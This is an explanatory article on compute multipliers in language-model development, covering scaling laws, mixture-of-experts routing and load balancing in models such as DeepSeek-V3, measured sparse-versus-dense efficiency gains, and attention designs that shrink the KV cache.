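# Compute multipliers in AI architecture, and the choice to publish or protect them

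## What is a compute multiplier, and where does the term come from?

A compute multiplier is a change in how developers build or train an AI model that improves results as much as extra computing power would. "Compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. If a new design matches the old one's quality with half the calculation, it is a 2x multiplier, and a company using it can train as though it had twice as many chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the term to public notice in Dwarkesh Patel's August 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, while explaining what his company kept secret even from most of its own staff.

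Some developers keep such changes as trade secrets. Others, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, describe theirs in technical reports that anyone may copy from. To judge either policy, readers need some concrete idea of what a multiplier is, which requires some background on how language models work.

### What a language model spends its compute on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs the model over a huge body of existing text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the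 parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions.

Loss is the average error of those predictions, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. A probability of one in four gives a loss of about 1.39, and one in two gives 0.69. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. He adds that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Strictly speaking, a multiplier measured in loss therefore describes only pretraining.

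Almost all of these models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, each token draws information from the tokens before it, which lets the model link a pronoun to the noun it stands for. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, passing its list of numbers through a few large matrices. In the standard design, the feed-forward part contains about two thirds of a layer's parameters. "Architecture" means how these parts are arranged, including the number and width of the layers, which earlier tokens attention can reach, and which parameters are used for each token.

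Counting the calculation is easier than one might expect. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so that is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore

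C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate leaves out the attention compute that grows with the length of the text. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the parameter count N must include only those in use.

What makes compute such a natural currency is the scaling law, the regular relation by which loss falls as training compute grows. One common way to write it is

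L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

Here E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove. The constants k and a come from fitting the curve to real training runs. Amodei told Patel that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, which he said one does not expect outside physics. He said specific abilities are very hard to predict, such as when a model will learn arithmetic. He also said that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why any of this holds.

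### The definition, and some arithmetic

Pick a level of loss. The multiplier of a new method is then

m = (compute the old method needs to reach that loss) / (compute the new method needs)

If the old method reaches the target with the 1.2 × 10²² FLOP above and the new one reaches it with 8 × 10²¹, then m is 1.5, and the new method uses a third less compute. If the developer instead uses the full 1.2 × 10²² FLOP with the new method, the model will be as good as one trained with the old method on 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Researchers call this 1.8 × 10²² FLOP the model's effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses effective compute as the product AC, where C is the training compute used and A is the multiplier from all algorithmic improvements so far.

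Research papers usually call the measured size of a multiplier its compute-equivalent gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, defines it the same way, so a gain of 2x means reaching the same loss with half the compute. Epoch AI got its figures by adding well-known improvements to a small version of the 2019 model GPT-2 and working out how much extra compute the unimproved version would have needed to match it.

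A small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute, so an improvement barely visible on a chart can justify months of a researcher's time. With a = 0.05 as a round figure, doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so a 2x multiplier cuts it by only about 3.4 percent. A method that lowers reducible loss by 1 percent is therefore equivalent to about 1.22x compute. Halving the reducible loss by adding compute alone would take about a million times as much.

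The answer depends heavily on the exponent. With a = 0.15, the same 1 percent drop in loss corresponds to a multiplier of only 1.07x. Converting a reported drop in loss into a multiplier therefore requires knowing how steep the curve is at that point.

Independent multipliers compound. Six separate gains of 1.2x give 1.2⁶, or about 3x, although none of the six would look like a breakthrough. But if two tricks fix the same training instability, they aren't independent, and the second adds little once the first is in place. This calculation also treats each multiplier as constant, when a method's advantage may grow or shrink as the training run gets bigger.

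### Where the term comes from

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic had kept its model's architecture from leaking when competitors had been less successful. Amodei declined to discuss anyone else's security, then said that Anthropic had found changes to model architecture that let it get more out of each training run. "We call them compute multipliers," he said, because each one amounts to owning extra compute. Only people who needed to know about a given multiplier knew about it, an arrangement that intelligence services call compartmentalization. Amodei gave no example, but when Patel asked a little later what kind of secret a training method is, he said that some of the secrets are like a one-line equation and others are more complicated.

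"We call them" suggests that the phrase was already house jargon at Anthropic. ("Computing multiplier" would mean the same thing, but "compute" is the word he used.)

The fullest early explanation came from outside the company, in James Betker's blog post *Compute Multipliers* (November 2023). Betker, then a researcher at OpenAI, had heard Amodei use the phrase in two podcasts and thought the field discussed it too little. He defines compute efficiency by how much compute a given set of design choices needs to reach a fixed loss on a test dataset. Any discovery that lowers this requirement "across all model scales" is a compute multiplier. A 20 percent gain in efficiency is equivalent to the developer having 20 percent more GPUs, the chips that do the training.

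Betker thinks the gain is worth slightly more than the equivalent chips. Because chips in a cluster constantly exchange data, a cluster that is 20 percent larger may run only 18 percent faster. He estimates that a 5 percent multiplier is worth about $5 million to a company that has spent $100 million on 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $25,000 each. With the multiplier, the company can buy fewer chips, train faster, or train a bigger and better model.

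Betker said he could not share specifics either, but that anyone proposing a new architecture, dataset, optimizer or setting should test it by holding compute fixed and comparing the loss with that of the existing method. Without this test, a record benchmark score proves little, since almost any design can achieve one with enough compute. Betker suspected that there would be far fewer papers if everyone ran the test, because most ideas would fail it.

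In January 2025, Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gave typical sizes for compute multipliers. DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at a lower training cost, and Nvidia's share price had fallen about 17 percent. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results were in line with normal progress. He wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, which are often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). On the 0.05 curve above, those would cut reducible loss by roughly 0.9, 3.4 and 11 percent.

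In Amodei's example, a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40 percent of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60 percent. A 2x multiplier would cut the cost of these models to $5 million and $50 million. Amodei says companies respond by spending more on training, because smarter models are so valuable that all the savings go into training them.

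Amodei also guessed at the total gain from algorithms each year. A 2020 paper from his team, then at OpenAI, had put it at about 1.68x, and he thought it was now around 4x. Two medium finds a year would produce a gain of that size, as would seven or eight small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares his guess with two similar estimates by converting each into the time it takes for the compute requirement to halve. The results are six, seven and a half, and eight months. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gives a faster rate, about sixfold a year. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited a large part of the recent jump in AI abilities to better algorithms, which reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

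### Architecture and the other sources of gain

None of those yearly rates measures architecture alone. Amodei's 2023 answer was about architectural innovations, but by 2025 he was also counting ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, and Betker's list included data and optimizers. Because the term now covers more than architecture, anyone who wants to know what architecture contributes has to separate it from the other improvements.

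Changes to the training recipe don't alter the finished model's structure. The recipe includes the optimizer, which is the rule for how far to adjust each parameter, and the balance between N and D. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts a recent optimizer called Muon at about 2x, which would make it a medium-sized multiplier by itself. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model, which Betker calls the landmark of that year, showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting the ratio lowered loss for the same compute without a new architecture.

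Under the formula, the size of a gain from better hardware use depends on the unit of measurement. FlashAttention, for instance, computes attention with the same result but moves far less data in and out of the chip's memory. Training finishes sooner and costs less, yet the model requires the same mathematical work. The multiplier is therefore about 1 in FLOP but clearly more in dollars or days. A plot of loss against FLOP won't show this gain, even though it matters to a company paying for the training.

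Better training text also shifts the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with combinations of the two. They could not fairly compare loss across models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of data improvements gave a compute multiplier of 12.0x, and six years of model improvements gave 3.7x. The 3.7x covers optimizers, initializations and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture, so architecture's own share is presumably smaller.

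That seems to count against architecture, and it is fair evidence that people who say "algorithmic progress" often mean cleaner data. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is about a thousandth of the modest training run in the worked example above. Small models have little capacity to waste, so careful data filtering helps them most, and Patel and Han think the data gains might matter less for large models. They also doubt that efficiency was ever the main contribution of model research. As models and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes very slow. Many of the important architectural changes eased these problems, making it possible to use more compute. A ratio measured at a budget where the old design still works can't capture that benefit.

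Sometimes nobody can say where a gain came from. According to the same forum comment, Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on a test of commonsense sentence completion with roughly a tenth of their compute. Nothing in the published method obviously explains the difference. Training data seems the likeliest explanation, but the comparison can't confirm this.

### Training a model and running it

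Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. It uses about 2N FLOP per token, since there are no adjustments to work out. Training takes 6ND FLOP, so inference matches it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A popular product can easily pass that point, after which a change that reduces inference compute may be worth more than one that reduced training compute.

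The two kinds of saving often come together. If a better design reaches the same loss with fewer parameters, both formulas shrink. Amodei wrote that shifts in the training curve also shift the inference curve, and gave as an example Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and sold for about a tenth of the price. (Prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner margins, so not all of that tenfold drop is algorithmic.)

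Training and inference savings can also occur separately. An optimizer that gets a model of the same size to the same loss on less text saves training compute but doesn't change the compute needed for each token the model later produces. A developer may also knowingly train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. This makes training less efficient, a multiplier below 1, but the developer accepts that because the smaller model needs less compute to produce each token. According to Patel and Han, frontier models go up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum for this reason.

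Architecture affects the cost of both training and running a model, and FLOP do not capture all of the cost of running it. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, and the chip has to fetch them from memory each time the model writes a new token. With long texts, this can take longer than the arithmetic. Amodei singled out two innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model. One was its handling of this cache. The other was mixture of experts, a way of giving a model many more parameters than it uses on any one token, which DeepSeek had pushed further than anyone before it.

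## How does a mixture of experts get more from the same compute?

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Because C ≈ 6 × N × D counts only the parameters in use, a developer can add parameters, and so give the model more room to learn, with hardly any extra calculation per token. Each expert is only a few matrices, and any specialty it has comes from training, not from a subject someone assigned to it.

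Researchers were already combining small networks this way in the early 1990s. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built the modern sparse version into language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. In 2021, William Fedus and colleagues, also at Google, simplified it for Transformers in *Switch Transformers* and scaled it to more than a trillion parameters.

### One token's path through the layer

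DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, makes a good worked example because the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions. A token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, u. For each expert i, the router stores another list of the same length, e_i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function. The result is expert i's score for this token:

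s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores. Dividing each of those scores by their sum gives weights g_i that add up to 1, and the output is

h = u + F_shared(u) + Σ g_i × F_i(u)

Here F_i is expert i's network, the sum runs over the K chosen experts, and F_shared is an extra expert that runs for every token. Suppose K is 2 and there are four experts, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two would run, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two would use no compute.

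DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three are ordinary, and each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 others, from which the router picks K = 8 for each token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters, so all the experts together hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. Attention and the other parts that always run bring the total used per token to 37 billion.

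### Why routers collapse, and two cures

Without a countermeasure, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that scores slightly higher at the start receives more tokens, so training improves it more, and it is then chosen even more often. Experts that receive no tokens are not adjusted and stay close to their random starting values. In the worst case, each layer of DeepSeek-V3 would have used the same eight experts for every token, leaving the other 248 useless.

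*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes this problem, routing collapse, from computational imbalance. Developers spread the experts over many chips. If one chip gets far more tokens than the rest, the others have to wait for it, so a model can run slowly even when its experts are well trained.

The older cure adds a penalty to the training loss:

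L = L_text + α × Σ f_i × P_i

The first factor, f_i, is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, scaled so that a perfectly even split gives 1. P_i is the average share of the router's score that expert i received. With an even split, the sum is 1. If every token went to the same 8 of 256 experts and the scores were just as lopsided, the sum would be 32. The formula includes P_i because it has a slope that training can follow, which f_i lacks because it is a count. Multiplying P_i by f_i pushes scores down hardest for the busiest experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes similar penalties for whole chips and for the traffic between them.

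Choosing α is difficult. The imbalance returns if α is too small, but if it is too large, training evens out the use of experts at the expense of prediction, because the penalty discourages specialization. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) also describes this conflict between the penalty and specialization.

DeepSeek balances the load between experts without changing the loss. Each expert gets an adjustable bias b_i, and the layer picks the K experts with the highest s_i + b_i. The weights g_i still come from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run but not how much each one counts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced the method and reported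 better performance and better balance than with the penalty, in models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

DeepSeek then repeated the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters. On the Pile, a public collection of text, the error fell from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte. The score on school mathematics problems rose from 70.7 to 74.5, but the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

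The improvement seems to come from loosening the balance requirement, not from removing the penalty. DeepSeek's old penalty required balance within each sequence of text, but there is good reason to use the experts unevenly on a page of Python code, for example. The bias is one convenient way to balance the load over a whole batch of sequences instead. In a smaller experiment in the same report, DeepSeek kept a penalty but applied it to whole batches. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 with the per-sequence penalty. The 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

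The 0.005 difference between the two penalties is worth roughly 1.05x compute on a scaling curve with an exponent of 0.05, and more if part of the loss is irreducible.

DeepSeek-V3 still used a per-sequence penalty as a safeguard, with α set to only 0.0001. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the bias and a slight penalty, but in the first few layers it replaces the learned choice of experts with hash routing, where a fixed function of the token's ID determines the experts. Because this function isn't learned, it can't collapse in the same way.

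### Smaller experts, and one that always runs

Early designs used a few large experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed splitting them into smaller ones and running proportionally more of them, which leaves the amount of computation per token unchanged. With 16 experts and two running, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight running, and 4,426,165,368 possible combinations. Each token can then get a set of experts that fits it more closely, and each expert can cover a narrower range of material.

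The same paper set aside some experts to run for every token. These shared experts can hold common knowledge, such as basic grammar, that each of the other experts would otherwise have to learn separately.

Experts can also be too small. In tests by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, loss fell as the experts shrank, then began to rise again. The best size was about a sixth of the model's width, which is smaller than DeepSeek-V3's experts. When the team weakened the balancing penalty, the best size was larger, presumably because a poor router can't choose well among many small experts. The team also found that one shared expert was about right for large training runs, although the number of shared experts mattered much less than the fraction of experts in use.

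### Why 18 times the parameters is not an 18x multiplier

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The work took 2.66 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, including later training stages and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This excludes its earlier research and test runs.

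A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need about 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the same total size on the same text, 18 times as much as the mixture of experts. A compute multiplier compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same loss. The 18x figure isn't one, because the dense model would reach a lower loss. A sparse layer computes roughly what a dense layer would if most of its blocks had to output zero for any given token. Training could find that arrangement inside the dense model if it were the best one available, so in principle the dense model should do at least as well. In practice, it can also use the parameters that the sparse model leaves idle.

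DeepSeek's own results contain a hint of the difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, far fewer than V3 has in total, yet it had a slightly lower error on the Pile, 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. If a parameter in a sparse model were worth as much as one in a dense model, V3 should have won comfortably. The two companies trained on different text, so this is weak evidence. (V3 beat Llama on most of the benchmarks in the same comparison, especially in mathematics and code, but DeepSeek had also increased the share of both in its training text.)

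### Measuring the multiplier at equal performance

To measure the gain properly, researchers train sparse and dense models on the same text and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Greater Leverage* with more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They belong to the Ling team, the Ant Group researchers who tested expert sizes. They call the compute multiplier of a sparse model over a dense one "efficiency leverage."

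To make the comparison fair, the team first worked out the best learning rate and batch size for each kind of model at each compute budget, since settings tuned for dense models would put sparse ones at a disadvantage. They found that, for the same compute, the best sparse model does less calculation per token than the best dense one and trains on more text. This may explain why a well-known 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues found the sparse models' advantage fading at larger sizes. That study used a fixed amount of text, so its sparse models may have been undertrained.

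With those settings in place, Tian and colleagues varied one feature at a time. In the most important series, they kept two routed experts running and raised the number available from 2 to 256. The calculation per token stayed the same and loss fell all the way, at every budget they tried. The advantage over dense models also grew with the budget. They then fitted a formula to the results. With its constants filled in, it is approximately

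m = (A + 0.0163)^(−p)

p = 0.0761 × log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117 × log₂G − 0.0167 × (log₂G)²

A is the fraction of experts that run for each token, including shared ones. C is the training compute. G is twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, which measures how finely the designer has divided the experts. These are the logarithm bases that reproduce the team's predictions. With A at 3.1 percent and G at 12, the formula gives about 4.6x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2x at 10²² FLOP.

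The constant 0.0163 limits the gain from sparsity, so the multiplier at 10²² FLOP levels off at about 14x as A shrinks toward zero. Halving A from 3.1 percent doubles the number of experts the developer has to store but raises the multiplier only from 7.2x to 9.4x.

To test the prediction, the team built a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times the compute. The models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The sparse model averaged 45.5 over a long list of benchmarks, and the dense one averaged 44.0.

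That sparse model has nearly 21 times as many total parameters as active ones, but its measured multiplier is about 7. Estimating the gain by dividing total by active parameters, as in the 18x figure for DeepSeek-V3, would have overstated it threefold.

The 7x figure is approximate because the two models' losses match closely but not exactly. Tian and colleagues describe the sparse model's final loss as lower in one place and as nearly matching in another. On a curve with an exponent of 0.05, a gap of 0.01 in a loss of around 2 is equivalent to about 10 percent of compute, so the true figure could easily be 6.5x or 8x. A multiplier measured in loss also doesn't have to hold for every ability, and the average score obscures some large differences between the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the sparse model scored 35.7 and the dense one 48.0, while on one coding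 test the sparse model led by 16 points.

The formula gives DeepSeek-V3 a multiplier of 11x or 12x. That is a more sensible guess than 18x, but still a guess, because V3's training run was thousands of times larger than the runs behind the formula. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law and not its exponent. In that case, the multiplier would stop growing with compute, and the figure for V3 would be lower.

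The multiplier can also fall below 1. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones in every configuration when trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends. They did better once the smaller ones had 5 times as much text and the larger ones 20 times as much. A developer that runs short of text may not get the full gain, because repeating the same text is a poor substitute for more. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that sparse models overfit to repeated data more than dense ones do.

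### What the FLOP count leaves out

The most obvious drawback is memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for a given token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 671 billion have to be kept in memory. At one byte each, they would not fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. In the Ling team's pair of equally good models, the sparse one needed a seventh of the dense one's compute but nearly three times its storage. Someone running a model on a single machine might reasonably prefer the dense one.

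Sparse models are also cheapest to run for companies with many users. To generate text, the chip has to fetch an expert's parameters from memory before using them, and the fetch takes the same time whether one token or two hundred are waiting. V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts per token, so each expert receives on average one token in 32. To give every expert 256 tokens at once, the system needs about 8,000 tokens in progress. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text with V3 was 320 chips, each holding one expert per layer.

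Because the experts are spread across chips, each token's numbers have to be sent to the chips that hold its experts at every sparse layer, and the results have to be sent back. In V3's training, this communication took about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek wrote scheduling software that let chips calculate for one group of tokens while sending data for another, but it still set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because connections between servers were about three times slower than those inside one. *DeepSeek-V4* drops that limit after a redesign of how the work is divided.

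The load also becomes uneven again once people start using the model. Training balances the experts over the training text, but users may ask for, say, a much larger share of code than that text contained. For V3, DeepSeek kept extra copies of the busiest experts and periodically updated which experts it copied, for example every ten minutes.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the Ling team's 7x figure includes none of these overheads, because it counts only theoretical FLOP. A company that copied V3's architecture without its supporting software could lose much of the gain because its chips would spend time waiting for data.

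### How sparse the models of 2026 are

Nearly all the large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, now use this design. DeepSeek's report on V4 gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the Pro version, with 49 billion active. *GLM-5* (2026) gives 744 billion, with 40 billion active, for a model from the Chinese company Z AI. The French company Mistral's model has a trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The figures below for the current leaders come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 highest on its general index of ability.

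| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | *GLM-5* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | Franzen |
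| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Artificial Analysis |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 6.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | Artificial Analysis |

The percentages depend a little on who counts the parameters. In *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 52 billion active parameters and notes that the 552 billion for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash excludes 196 billion more in a separate lookup memory. The list covers 94 sparse models. Many of the small ones use 10 to 20 percent of their parameters at a time, which makes sense if their users have little memory to spare.

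Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. In the company's internal tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on most benchmarks. Sparsity can't account for all of the improvement, because DeepSeek had also changed the optimizer and the attention design, and trained on more than twice as much text as for V3.

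Making an already sparse model sparser brings a modest gain. Z AI increased the number of routed experts per layer from 160 in GLM-4.5 to 256 in GLM-5 and kept nine running, including the shared one, which lowered the fraction in use from 5.6 to 3.5 percent. By the Ling team's formula, that change alone gives a compute multiplier of about 1.2x at 10²² FLOP, but it requires storing 96 more experts in every sparse layer.

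## How do changes to attention save compute and memory?

A mixture of experts lets the feed-forward part of a layer use little compute for its size. The compute and memory that attention uses depend on how much text the model is handling. They hardly matter for a short question, but when an AI agent is partway through a large programming job, with hundreds of thousands of tokens already in its context, attention can take most of the arithmetic and a great deal of the memory. Developers reduce these demands by storing less about each token, by reading only some of the tokens, or by replacing most attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size.

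### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. It then mixes the values, with more weight on those whose keys matched the query better:

w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_j / √d)

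output = Σ w_i × v_i

The number of entries in the query is d. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This weighting is called softmax, and full attention applies it to every earlier token. Each layer runs many such calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices.

A text of N tokens contains about N²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one. In each head of dimension d, a pair takes about 2d FLOP for the comparison and 2d for the mixing. A layer with H heads therefore needs about 2 × H × d × N² FLOP. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) uses the same formula. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the compute, and going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the number of pairs from half a million to 500 billion.

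### Why the cache limits how cheaply a model runs

The intermediate results in the KV cache are the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model needs again for every new token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size per token as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 heads of length 128. If every head stored its own keys and values at two bytes per number, each token would take 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 4.0 MB. At 128,000 tokens, the longest text V3 can handle, the cache would reach 512 GB for a single user.

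Many users can share one fetch of the parameters from memory, but each conversation needs its own cache. *FengHuang* (2025) describes large serving systems that reserve most of a chip's memory for the cache to serve more users. A terabyte of spare memory would hold only one conversation with a 512 GB cache.

The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they write. If eight chips share the 512 GB and each reads 3 terabytes a second, a round figure for recent hardware, reading the cache once takes about 0.021 seconds. The server could then write at most 47 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic took no time.

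### Storing less about each token

The simplest saving comes from grouped-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but shares one set of keys and values with the other heads in its group. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave its M2 model 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads, which cuts the key-value cache to a sixth of its size without sharing. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* compares two Llama models at 128,000 tokens. The older Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which doesn't use sharing, needs a 105 GB cache, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which does, needs 42 GB despite being more than five times as large.

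Multi-query attention is the extreme case, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Each head compares its own queries with the same keys and mixes the same values, so the heads can differ less in what they do.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory without making the heads share. For each token, a learned matrix squeezes the layer's 7,168 input numbers into a list c of only 512, the latent vector. Two more matrices for each head i can expand it again:

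k_i = K_i × c

v_i = V_i × c

The cache holds only c, yet each head still has its own keys and values. The chip doesn't need to rebuild the keys, because q · (K_i × c) equals (K_iᵀ × q) · c. It can apply the matrix once to the new query and then compare the result directly with every stored c. A similar rearrangement works for the values. The usual way of marking position would interfere with this shortcut, because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. DeepSeek therefore also stores a separate key of 64 numbers for position, which all heads share.

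This makes 576 numbers per layer. At 2 bytes per number, 61 layers take about 70 KB per token. The table shows each design applied to a model with V3's dimensions.

| Design | Numbers stored per layer and token | Cache per token | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 128 separate heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| 8 shared key-value heads | 2,048 | 250 KB | 32 GB |
| 1 shared key-value head | 256 | 31 KB | 4 GB |
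| Latent attention | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

A terabyte would hold 111 full-length conversations instead of one, and the limit that cache reads place on the eight chips' generation speed would rise to about 2,700 tokens a second.

How much memory latent attention saves depends heavily on the comparison. It makes the cache 57 times smaller than 128 separate heads would, but few large models still used separate heads by the time V3 appeared. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares V3's 70 KB cache with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B and 327 KB for Qwen2.5 72B, both of which use shared heads. V3's cache is about a seventh the size of Llama's and a fifth the size of Qwen's.

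The shortcut also requires more arithmetic. Each head compares 576 numbers instead of 192 and mixes 512 instead of 128, so a pair of tokens takes about 3.4 times as many FLOP. Latent attention would therefore look worse if measured only in FLOP, but DeepSeek can accept the extra arithmetic because the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that performance stays comparable to full attention, based on tests of the earlier V2 model.

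### Reading fewer tokens

In a long text, most softmax weights are close to zero. Sparse attention is designed to use only the tokens that matter and skip the rest, but it is difficult to find those tokens without first computing every weight.

DeepSeek's answer, introduced in its V3.2 model in 2025, was a small extra component called the lightning indexer. It has a few heads of its own, with short queries and keys. For each earlier token s it computes a rough score,

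I_s = Σ a_h × max(0, q_h · k_s)

where the sum runs over the indexer's heads and a_h is a weight that depends on the current token. The layer keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on those alone. According to Lai and colleagues, V3.2 scores tokens one by one, and all heads in a layer use the same selection.

Selecting which tokens to attend to reduces memory reads and arithmetic, but not storage. The cache still has to keep every token, because the model may skip one now and need it a thousand tokens later.

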